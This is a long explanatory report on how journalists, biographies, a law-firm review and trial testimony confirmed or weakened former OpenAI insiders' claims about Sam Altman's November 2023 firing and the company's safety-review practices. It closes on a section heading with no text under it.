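# How journalists, books and court records tested the accounts of former OpenAI insiders

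## The insiders, their claims and what counts as confirmation

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity. Its nonprofit board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive even after the company took on outside investors. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

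Former OpenAI executives, directors and safety researchers have described what they say happened inside the company. Journalists have interviewed them, and lawyers have questioned several of them under oath. To judge their accounts, it helps to know what role each person had at the company and how far a second or third telling of the same story confirms it.

### The November 2023 firing

The board voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that condenses reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI (2023) announced his removal the next day. It said a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example.

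The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

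On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman was fired over a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", not malfeasance or safety practices. Oreskovic (2023) relayed the memo from Axios in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, along with reports that by Sunday Murati and other executives were pressing the board to take Altman back. At one meeting the executives said their whole team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within half an hour. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman.

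D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board, OpenAI told its staff. Sutskever stayed at the company until May 2024, then founded Safe Superintelligence. Murati returned to her old job, later left, and now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company.

Sutskever and Murati, two of the most important witnesses against Altman, both signed the letter that week demanding his return. Sutskever told a court in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He could have signed for that reason and still believed every word of his complaint, so his signature alone is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

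### What each insider could see

Much of what the public knows about these people's evidence comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, sued Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath outside the courtroom, in a deposition. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is unusually helpful for working out who knew what, because OpenAI's lawyer kept asking him how he knew things.

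Sutskever worked with Altman for years and also sat on the board, so he has firsthand knowledge of what Altman told him in both roles. For instance, he testified that Altman told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He heard his own half of this directly from Altman. But Murati was his source for much else in the 52-page memo on Altman that he sent to the three outside directors in autumn 2023.

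Murati had the closest view of daily management. She ran research, product and safety and dealt with Altman directly. But she was not a director, and she could learn only from others what Altman told the board in her absence.

Toner and McCauley can say what Altman told the board, or failed to tell it, but they were poorly placed to watch the company at work. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the offices about as often as there were board meetings, and said only that the two women "seemed to have some familiarity" with operations. Toner testified that a starting point for Altman's firing was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns.

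The safety staff who left later had less contact with Altman but saw more of the work. Jan Leike, who left in 2024, led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three know how OpenAI handled their own work and what it told them as they left, but their account has no bearing on the events of 2023.

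### The claims, and the Deployment Safety Board

The insiders' claims fall into three kinds:

1. Altman misled colleagues and directors. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".
2. OpenAI skipped safety procedures, or starved safety work of resources.
3. OpenAI silenced or punished its critics, by means of contracts that forbade departing staff to criticise it or by dismissing people.

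Several disputes about candour and procedure concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest backer. Both companies described the board in papers for the British government's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff prepared files for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, drawing on adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and sometimes on outside evaluations.

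OpenAI (2023) stated that the DSB had to approve any decision by either company to deploy such a model, and that GPT-4 was the first to qualify. The DSB had no say in whether to train a model. Microsoft also ran its own review once a model was part of a product.

Testing a claim that a release bypassed the DSB means finding out whether the model crossed a threshold and whether an approval exists. The paperwork that should show both belongs to OpenAI and Microsoft.

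Claims about procedure are easily confused with claims about honesty. Murati testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Even if the model did go through the board, Altman's statement to her could still have been false. If the model skipped review because it fell below the threshold, no one broke a rule, but the question of what he told her would remain unresolved.

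Claims about resources can be more definite. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023, but an outsider would need its internal allocation records to confirm whether the team got that share. Claims about silencing vary in how easily they can be confirmed. A contract can settle whether OpenAI restricted what people might say, but why it fired somebody is much harder to establish, since a manager can have two reasons and state only one.

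### How to test a claim

The first test of an insider's account is how close the insider was to the event. If Altman says something to Murati and she repeats it to Sutskever, she has firsthand knowledge of what Altman said, but Sutskever can swear only that she told him. Sutskever came to this view somewhat late, saying in his deposition that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this" and calling secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

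An invented case shows how one witness can look like three separate sources. Rosa, a hospital pharmacist, says the director falsely assured her that the ethics committee had approved a drug trial. She tells her colleague Tom, who puts the story into a memo for the hospital's trustees. One newspaper quotes Rosa as "a person familiar with the matter", a second interviews a trustee who has read Tom's memo, and a third prints the memo. A reader of all three articles counts an anonymous insider, a trustee and a document, but the story comes only from Rosa. If she misheard the director, all three articles are wrong.

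If Rosa has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken, that chance is still one in five after three articles repeat her account. If three people had each heard the director on separate occasions, with the same chance of error and no contact between them, the chance that all three were mistaken would be less than one in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The committee's minutes would show whether it approved the trial, but not what the director said to Rosa. Confirming that would require another person who was in the room or the director's own email.

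Anonymity makes it harder for readers to check whether accounts are independent or share a source. The reporter knows whether two unnamed sources are different people, and whether one of them is also quoted by name in the same article, but readers have to trust the reporter. Anonymous testimony can still be true, and people who fear for their jobs or their shares may not be willing to speak any other way.

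Documents can't be misremembered, but they record only what their writers knew. Sutskever's memo, for example, proves only that he told three directors certain things in autumn 2023. A message Altman typed is better evidence of what he said than any memo about it.

An oath discourages lying because perjury is a crime, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes or turn hearsay into first-hand knowledge. Cross-examination may help more, since a hostile lawyer can ask whether the witness ever checked. The Musk trial relied heavily on sworn testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) concluded that no decisive document had emerged after two weeks, and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict settled Musk's claims about the company's mission but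 did not decide whether Altman had lied to his executives.

An admission by the accused party carries more weight than other kinds of confirmation, because that party has strong reason to withhold it. A denial carries much less, since honest and dishonest people both deny accusations. Altman told the jury that he believed himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", so there is no general admission to find, but admissions on particular points are worth looking for.

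A claim counts as confirmed when the accused party admits it or when evidence independent of the original witness supports it. It counts as contradicted when evidence of the same quality goes against it. All other claims are unverified, though some may well be true.

### Who stands to gain

Almost everyone in this dispute has a personal interest in it. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He also runs a company that competes with OpenAI, as does Murati. He said in his deposition that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, "because I don't know who else it would be". His interests conflict, but his shares give him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, which makes the parts of his testimony that hurt it somewhat more credible.

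As independent directors, Toner and McCauley held no equity in OpenAI, but they have reason to defend a decision that failed within a week and cost them their seats. OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Sutskever recalled that the board briefly discussed merging with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, and that Toner seemed the most supportive of the directors. This account rests on his memory of calls he took part in, and he said he was very unhappy about the idea.

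In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say the way OpenAI dismissed them has frightened their former colleagues. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's reply that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not disclosed specifics, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Each side's reputation would suffer if the other's account were accepted.

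OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the trial and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk, whose lawyers put much of the insiders' testimony before the jury, owns a competing AI business. These interests don't show that anyone lied, but they are a reason to check claims most carefully when they serve the speaker's interests and to give somewhat more weight to claims that don't.

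### The WilmerHale review

One inquiry had enough access to settle much of this. The new board promised an independent review as part of the settlement that followed Altman's return, and a committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw it. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. Sutskever, whom they interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far from the process to vouch for the investigation.

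On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm had concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman led to his firing, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The new board declared full confidence in him and restored his seat as a director.

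Two of WilmerHale's findings concern only the directors' motives. The firm concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That means the directors did fire Altman for the reason they gave, a lack of candour, but it does not establish that he had lacked candour. The firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, which fits Lightcap's memo and Toner's later testimony. This does not show whether OpenAI followed its safety rules.

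The summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust, as Gerut (2024) pointed out the same day in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. OpenAI did not publish a list of the statements the directors had thought misleading, or say which ones WilmerHale had checked and what it had concluded about them. An outsider therefore cannot use the review to confirm or contradict any single episode the insiders describe.

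## What the books and newspapers found through interviews

WilmerHale's interviews stayed private, so the public learned about particular episodes mainly from journalists who did their own. The most extensive accounts are in two books published in May 2025: *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by Keach Hagey, and *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI by Karen Hao, a former Wall Street Journal correspondent. Before the books came out, The Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from Hagey's that March, and The Atlantic ran an adaptation from Hao's.

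### How Hagey and Hao did their reporting

Altman disliked the idea of Hagey's book, and she prepared to write it without him before he agreed to several long interviews, according to a conversation with her paraphrased in All Global News' *Sam Altman Biography*. She conducted more than 250 interviews, according to Linden Tree Books' *The Optimist* page. Those interviews covered Altman's whole life and included family, teachers and early investors who knew nothing of the events of November 2023. Al-Sibai noted in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey relied on dozens of interviews with insiders for her account of the firing.

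OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao, and Altman criticised her book on social media. Big Think reported that she spoke to more than 260 people, and Fortune (2025) reported that about 90 of them were current or former OpenAI employees. She also drew on correspondence, Slack conversations and other documents.

Readers often can't tell who is behind a given sentence in either account. Hao, for instance, cites "people present at the time" for her report that Sutskever assured his scientists that a bunker for the day AGI arrived would be optional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a long commentary on Hagey's excerpt, could only presume from the excerpt's content and timing that Murati had talked to Hagey. Hao and Hagey also drew largely on the same sources, so their agreement may only mean that the same person talked to both.

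### What Hagey's excerpt added

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

Someone other than Toner could check both halves of this claim. Altman was addressing the board, so other directors could confirm or deny that he said it, and the DSB's files would show what it approved. Neither check depends on Murati or on Sutskever's memo, which came months later. But the public has seen no approval records, and even complete records wouldn't show whether Altman was lying or had carelessly repeated something a colleague told him.

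In 2023 Toner co-authored a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety and criticised OpenAI's. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board over it, but McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz thinks this alone required Altman's dismissal, because it amounted to deceiving one director about another to gain control of the board.

Only Altman had firsthand knowledge of the whole story. Sutskever knows what Altman told him, and McCauley knows what she had said to Altman. Together, their accounts make a strong case, because each supplies a part that the other could not have seen. Toner said publicly in May 2024, ten months before the excerpt appeared, that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out, as *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported. She was in neither conversation and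 must have learned of the story from the others, so her account shows only that it was not new in 2025.

Hagey's largest addition was Murati's part in building the case. Murati complained to the directors about how Altman ran the company. One complaint was that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised these complaints with Altman, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and continued until she told him she would not take her feedback to the board. Sutskever collected dozens of examples of what he considered lies and other bad conduct, many backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack. He sent them to Toner in self-deleting PDFs through Gmail.

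The excerpt also covers a test of GPT-4 in India, a startup fund that Altman owned, and the story about GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers. It says the directors kept a damaging silence after firing Altman because they were counting on Murati's support and did not want to reveal how much of their information came from her. They did not tell Murati why they had fired him, even as they asked her to take his job. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise on the directors' side, finds no excuse for that.

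### Who moved first, and why

Hao tells much the same story about who acted. In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to a separate Fortune article (2025). The directors already had their own doubts. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes the Atlantic adaptation, reports that they had discovered Altman had not been forthcoming on a range of issues, including a breach of the DSB's procedures.

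In both accounts, the outside directors were uneasy before Sutskever and Murati came forward, and the two executives' complaints led them to fire Altman. Newspapers had reported part of this by the end of 2023. According to one report, Sutskever approached fellow directors in early October with about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives and recommended that they fire him.

The books differ more over motive. Hao attributes the firing to an ideological rift, according to Big Think. Altman and his allies held that only a for-profit company could raise the money to build AGI, while their opponents feared that private capital would stop AGI from serving everyone. Hagey's excerpt puts more weight on power struggles and on Altman's treatment of colleagues. Hagey writes that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after Altman promised both him and Pachocki that they could direct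 the company's research, a double promise that lost OpenAI months of work.

A November 2023 article in the Deccan Herald cited three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking, who described a conflict between fast growth and AI safety. Two of them also said he resented his diminished role. A New York Times reconstruction that December, which the Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, described years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a chance to profit from it.

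The two explanations are more closely related than they seem. Both remarks Hao quotes are about Altman's fitness to be in charge, and neither mentions a dangerous model or an unsafe release. But someone who expects AGI soon has more reason than most to mind if the person building it is dishonest. Because nobody can observe a motive, the interviews are much stronger evidence of the complaints than of the motives behind them.

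### Murati's reply to the New York Times

Murati's role first became public a year before Hagey's excerpt, and she objected. On 7 March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had shared her concerns with the board. In a tweet announcing the story, Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) wrote that Murati had "approached the board" in the weeks before the firing.

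Murati answered the same day on OpenAI's internal Slack, and later on X. She wrote that the former directors were trying to "scapegoat me with anonymous and misleading claims". Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted that line when she resigned that September. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) gives a fuller version of her response. She said the board had asked her for feedback on Altman, and she had told it only what she had already told him. She described her relationship with him as "strong and productive", and said she had never supported the firing and had "fought the actions aggressively".

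The Decoder's headline goes further than her reply did. She conceded the central fact in the Times story, that she gave the directors critical feedback about Altman before they fired him. She disputed who started the conversation and what she wanted from it.

Later accounts support some of this. She did fight the firing after it happened, by joining the executives' ultimatum and signing the staff letter. Hagey's story about the head of human resources and the private memo in the Times story both fit her claim that she had taken her criticisms to Altman first. But in Hagey's story, Altman brought the head of human resources to every private meeting with his deputy until she promised not to talk to the board, so the two did not have a strong and productive relationship, at least at that point.

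Murati's claim that she merely answered questions is less well supported. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn with complaints about Altman. Hagey writes that Murati brought the directors a long list of grievances, and her screenshots make up much of the material Sutskever gave them. Toner testified in 2026 that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own, according to a report from The Verge that The Verge Today (2026) copied. A director may still have asked the first question, but this evidence makes it hard to accept that the Times misled anyone about Murati's importance.

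She may also have been right about the paper's sources. If former directors did supply the story, they had an interest in showing that a respected executive had shared their worries. That is a reason to treat their tone cautiously, but she had confirmed the main point herself.

### The effective altruists and the secret breakthrough

Two more dramatic explanations spread in the first weeks. One was that effective altruists had taken over the board to stop or destroy OpenAI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity. Toner and McCauley both worked for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, which made this explanation seem more plausible.

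It also existed inside the company before the firing. Hagey's excerpt, as described in The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, opens with a dinner in Los Angeles at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about the movement's influence at OpenAI. Thiel told him that half the company believed in such ideas. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that, in the days before the vote, OpenAI executives were using a Slack channel that Sutskever could read to discuss how to shed the company's associations with effective altruism.

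The warning and the Slack messages are evidence of what Altman's circle feared, but not of what the directors did. The complaints in Hagey's excerpt concern false statements, withheld information and mistreated staff, and much of the material came from Murati, who then worked to bring Altman back. Those facts fit poorly with an effective-altruist plot. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). She had a stake in saying so whether or not it was true, but WilmerHale, which had no such stake, also found that safety concerns had not driven the decision.

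Mowshowitz thinks the fear of effective altruists matters instead as Altman's reason for trying to remove Toner. He is also annoyed that Hagey began with Thiel, because hurried readers may think the dinner explains the firing. Some evidently do, since the show notes for a Hagey interview on the podcast Keen On America present her as attributing the firing to tensions between AI safety advocates and commercial interests.

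The other theory involved a letter. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery involved Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a project that could solve some school-level maths problems. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two people familiar with the matter, and its reporters had not seen the letter. The two sources described the letter as one of several factors in the CEO's removal, but many retellings left that out.

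A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received a warning letter about Q* and that research progress had played no part in the firing, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*. Casey Newton also reported in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* that the board had received no letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) relayed a report from The Messenger, in which two people familiar with the board's thinking said it was not clear that anyone had ever written one. All three reports may rely on the same one or two people near the board, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single denial.

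On the other hand, people close to the board are well placed to know what it received, and nobody has produced the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson also told The Atlantic that researchers' concerns had not prompted the directors' decision. Q* was a real project, though two people who knew about it doubted that it was much of a breakthrough. Mowshowitz's list of grievances from Hagey's excerpt includes nothing about it. The claim that a letter about Q* reached the board and helped bring Altman down therefore counts as contradicted. Whether some researchers drafted such a letter remains unverified.

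Newton's sources also denied receiving another letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". It appeared briefly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Musk posted a link to it. The accusation resembles what Toner later said under oath, but the letter doesn't corroborate her account because it is unsigned and its origin is unknown.

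### Whether Hagey settled the matter

Mowshowitz concluded from the excerpt that most of the important questions about the firing "are now definitively answered". Newton's newsletter, Platformer, ran a piece with a similar conclusion in its headline, *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*. Mowshowitz had argued since 2023 that the directors fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, and he took Hagey's reporting, along with some anonymous sources of his own, as confirmation. He wrote that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members "are outright lying about what happened".

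That leaves out directors who believed something untrue. If Murati had misunderstood an exchange with Altman, the mistake could have passed into Sutskever's memo, the board's reasoning and, if Mowshowitz is right about her being a source, Hagey's excerpt, without anyone lying. Mowshowitz's anonymous sources help only if they knew of the events some other way, which readers can't check.

Mowshowitz also pasted the article into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which agreed that the firing appeared justified if the reporting was accurate. One of his readers objected that such a prompt would get a yes whatever the article contained. A more basic problem is that Claude had only the article to judge from.

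The shared-source problem is most serious for the complaints about Altman's management, where Murati is both the main witness and the supplier of the screenshots. Even there, a screenshot of a message Altman wrote would be good evidence of what he wrote, whoever saved it. The three enhancements and the story about McCauley depend on directors rather than Murati. The directors spent weeks comparing notes before they voted and share an interest in defending the vote, but each had some direct knowledge.

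Hagey settled what the directors' case against Altman was, which their silence in November 2023 had left almost entirely to guesswork. She also made the rival theories look weak. Her reporting leaves open whether each accusation is true. To judge the two strongest, an outsider would still want to see the DSB's approvals and Altman's account of what he said to Sutskever.

### The water error in Hao's book

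Hao's reliability came into question over a passage unrelated to the firing. In a chapter on the environment, she wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed by the entire population" (quoted in Undark, 2025, republished from WIRED). Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged this figure in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*.

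Hao first replied that her figure for the town, 5,097,946 litres in 2019, came from the local water agency's answer to a freedom of information request, and she sent him the document. The agency had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the town's consumption look a thousand times too small. Dividing the figure by the town's roughly 88,000 residents would have exposed the mistake, because it gives about 58 litres each for the year, or less than a glass of water a day.

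Hao acknowledged the error in November 2025 and published a correction the next month. Google's environmental report allowed for 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, which is 1.045 times the residents' 5.10 billion. Hao (2025) therefore now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population". Masley puts the true ratio nearer 0.22, because he expects the centre to draw much less than its permitted maximum. Hao declined to apply a discount because she said any particular one would be speculation. She also changed a sentence on AI's worldwide water demand that had confused water "consumed" with water withdrawn.

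The mistake shows that Hao and her publisher printed a striking number without a basic check, so other calculations in the book deserve some suspicion. But it is weak evidence against her reporting on OpenAI. She did not misread a witness or invent anything, and the OpenAI chapters broadly agree with Hagey's excerpt and later testimony where they overlap. She also explained the error publicly and showed her arithmetic.

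But Masley could find it only because the book gave a figure and Hao shared the document it came from. A reader who doubts an unnamed employee's memory of what Murati said in 2023 has no comparable document to request.

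## What sworn testimony confirmed and weakened

Lawyers can ask witnesses how they know what they claim, which readers of Hagey or Hao can't do with unnamed sources. On 1 October 2025, lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever in San Francisco for most of a day. The following spring, he and Altman testified before a jury in Oakland, which also watched recorded depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley.

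### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever's memo to the three outside directors was an exhibit at his deposition. On its first page he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Later pages gave examples under headings such as "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" and included screenshots, most or all of them from Murati.

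Sutskever had already told the directors this in conversation. He testified that they then asked him for supporting material, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. By then Sutskever thought they should fire Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

So Sutskever was writing the case against Altman, for readers who had asked to see it. He had no reason to include anything in Altman's favour, and Altman had no chance to answer, though the examples may still be true.

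Most of what the public can read of the memo comes from passages that lawyers read aloud. Sutskever's lawyers wanted the copies back after the deposition and marked the transcript for attorneys' eyes only. In the published pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the lawyers quote or describe about ten of the memo's 52 pages, usually only a heading and a sentence or two from each. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. Musk's side did not have it at the time, and the deposition ended with the lawyers arguing over whether anyone had asked for it.

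### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Hagey reported that Altman had falsely said OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the DSB. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now chief strategy officer.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew. He said that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was secondhand.

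Sutskever did not retract the claim, and said he had learned no facts that changed his view. But his testimony showed that he had based this part of his memo only on Murati's word, which he believed.

On 6 May 2026, the jury heard Murati's recorded deposition. A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth about the legal department's decision, and she said "No." Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati had checked with Kwon, found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and made sure, to be safe, that the model went through the board. Peters does not name the model, but the details match the episode in Sutskever's memo.

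This is much better evidence than the memo because Murati heard Altman and Kwon herself, but it still comes from one person. Kwon's own testimony about what he told Altman could go a long way toward settling the matter, but Peters gives Kwon's side only as Murati described it. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or another lawyer may have told him something different. A message in which Altman made the claim would also help, and the memo's screenshots may include one. Until Kwon's account or Altman's own words become public, the claim that Altman misinformed Murati is well supported but unverified. It is even harder to establish that he did so on purpose.

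The claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review has weaker support. Murati testified that the model went through the board and that she had made sure it did. Yet the day after the jury watched her deposition, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, still contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. He was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reported Schizer's reply that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer did not know what had happened to the model, and he gave his opinion on the assumption that Molo would prove the facts.

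Some press coverage also blurred the distinction. Business Insider, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, wrote that witnesses had "shared stories about the company launching products without the proper safety reviews". That may be true of other launches, but the witness who accused Altman of the false statement also testified that the GPT-4 Turbo review took place, which contradicts the claim that it was skipped. The DSB's records could still change that conclusion, for instance by showing that the review came only after the release.

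### What else Sutskever left unchecked

Before running OpenAI, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Sutskever wrote in his memo to OpenAI's directors that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Under questioning, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it, and the transcript does not show how Lightcap came to know it. The memo is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, which remains unverified.

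Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he had not checked it with Brockman. The memo said Altman had brought the head of human resources, Diane Yoon, into his meetings with Murati, but Sutskever never spoke to Yoon. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me," and that he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me".

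He later came to think that secondhand knowledge calls for further investigation, but he had already suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, among them Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had done so, and he recalled no discussion with other board members about it. He called the process "rushed", which fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors had acted in haste, and he blamed the board's inexperience.

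His admissions weaken the memo as an independent source, but they don't show that its contents are wrong. Some of the screenshots showed texts between Altman and Brockman, which do not depend on Murati's word. His complaint that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run also had a firsthand basis, which Eddy's questions did not address.

### How far to trust Murati

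Much of the case against Altman came through Murati, so her reliability matters. Her trial testimony was broadly consistent with what she had told Sutskever. When asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

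An earlier document supports part of this. On 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her complaint that constant panic "generates chaos and churn" and her request that he bring concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others. She therefore can't have invented these grievances in late 2023 to justify his removal.

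Testimony at the trial weakened Murati's 2024 statement that she had never supported the firing. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". He may have done most of the talking, but these discussions went beyond answering directors' requests for feedback. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision.

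Murati's messages complicate Hagey's account that the directors asked her to take over without telling her why they had fired Altman. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, three days after the firing was announced, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Even if they withheld their reasons at first, they had explained them by then. She still hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this", and her name came first on the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

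Her public support for Altman that week is weak evidence about whether he lied to her. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the firing, and she called her criticism of him "completely management related". She now runs a rival company, which is a reason for caution. But she also told Musk's lawyers that the model had gone through review, an answer they can't have wanted, and this makes the rest of her account of the episode somewhat more believable.

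### Hagey's article and a misleading headline

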